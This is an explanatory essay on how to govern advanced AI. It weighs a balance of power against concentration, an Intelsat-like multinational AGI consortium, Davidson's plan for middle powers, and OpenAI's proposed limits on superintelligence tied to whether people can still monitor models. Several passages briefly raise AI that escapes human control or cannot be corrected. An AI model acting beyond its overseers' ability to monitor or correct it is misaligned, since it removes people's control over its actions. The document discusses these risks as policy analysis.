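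Having more powers makes a disaster less likely if it requires all of them to fail, and more likely if any one of them can cause it. Suppose each of five powers has an independent 20 percent chance of becoming a tyranny. The chance that all five do is about 0.03 percent, while a single dominant power would have a 20 percent chance of subjecting everyone to tyranny. More powers would increase the risk of an engineered pandemic, because any one of them could start it. People's views on concentrated power may depend largely on which of these disasters they fear more.

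A balance of power would also benefit governments more than ordinary people. Amodei warns that the world could split into spheres like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with no power able to conquer the others and each repressing its own population. Davidson's hopes for a balance depend on most of the powers being democracies.

In a multinational project, countries would own the technology together instead of competing for it. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a strong version in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A milder precedent is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States started with 61 percent of the votes, and a later agreement limited any member to 40 percent. The Americans gave up control gradually,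 and other countries gained a say they would not have had as customers of an American company. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist peacefully, but a second AGI project would keep the race going, so an AGI consortium would need China as a member. Washington would then have to share its most sensitive technology with its main rival.

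In the second stage of Davidson's plan for middle powers, AI would refuse to subjugate other countries, but the leader could keep its wealth. He adds in the Forethought essay that people elsewhere could still become very rich, and that developers might also train the AI to guarantee other countries equal access to the best models so that they didn't fall so far behind. Such a promise would be hard to check. The plan also needs AI that reliably keeps the goals its developers gave it, which Tegmark says nobody knows how to build. And if no government could overrule the AI, every country would again live under an unchecked power, unless they kept some joint means of correcting it.

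On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed restraining the technology itself by having AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman's reason goes beyond Tegmark's. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would set the first limit according to whether people could still monitor what models do, but they gave no figure and didn't say who would check compliance or what would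 happen to a company that cheated.

One proposal for limiting AI progress would measure it by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Companies can make a model more capable in other ways, for example by training it on tasks or letting it reason for longer, so a limit on perplexity alone would leave them plenty of room to race. The proposal is also addressed to companies, but a lasting limit would need governments, including China's, to enforce it.

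Unlike the other arrangements, a limit that everyone obeyed would shorten the lead, because the leader would have to stop there while its rivals caught up. If a rival is six months behind when the leader reaches the limit, its models will match the leader's six months later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* does not make this argument, though it does say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Because the limit would let rivals catch up, a leader that hoped to dominate would have good reason to refuse it, and a country that was behind would have good reason to sign. Unless the agreement also covered computing power, however, a country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of the same model, so it could still do far more research and build far more weapons.
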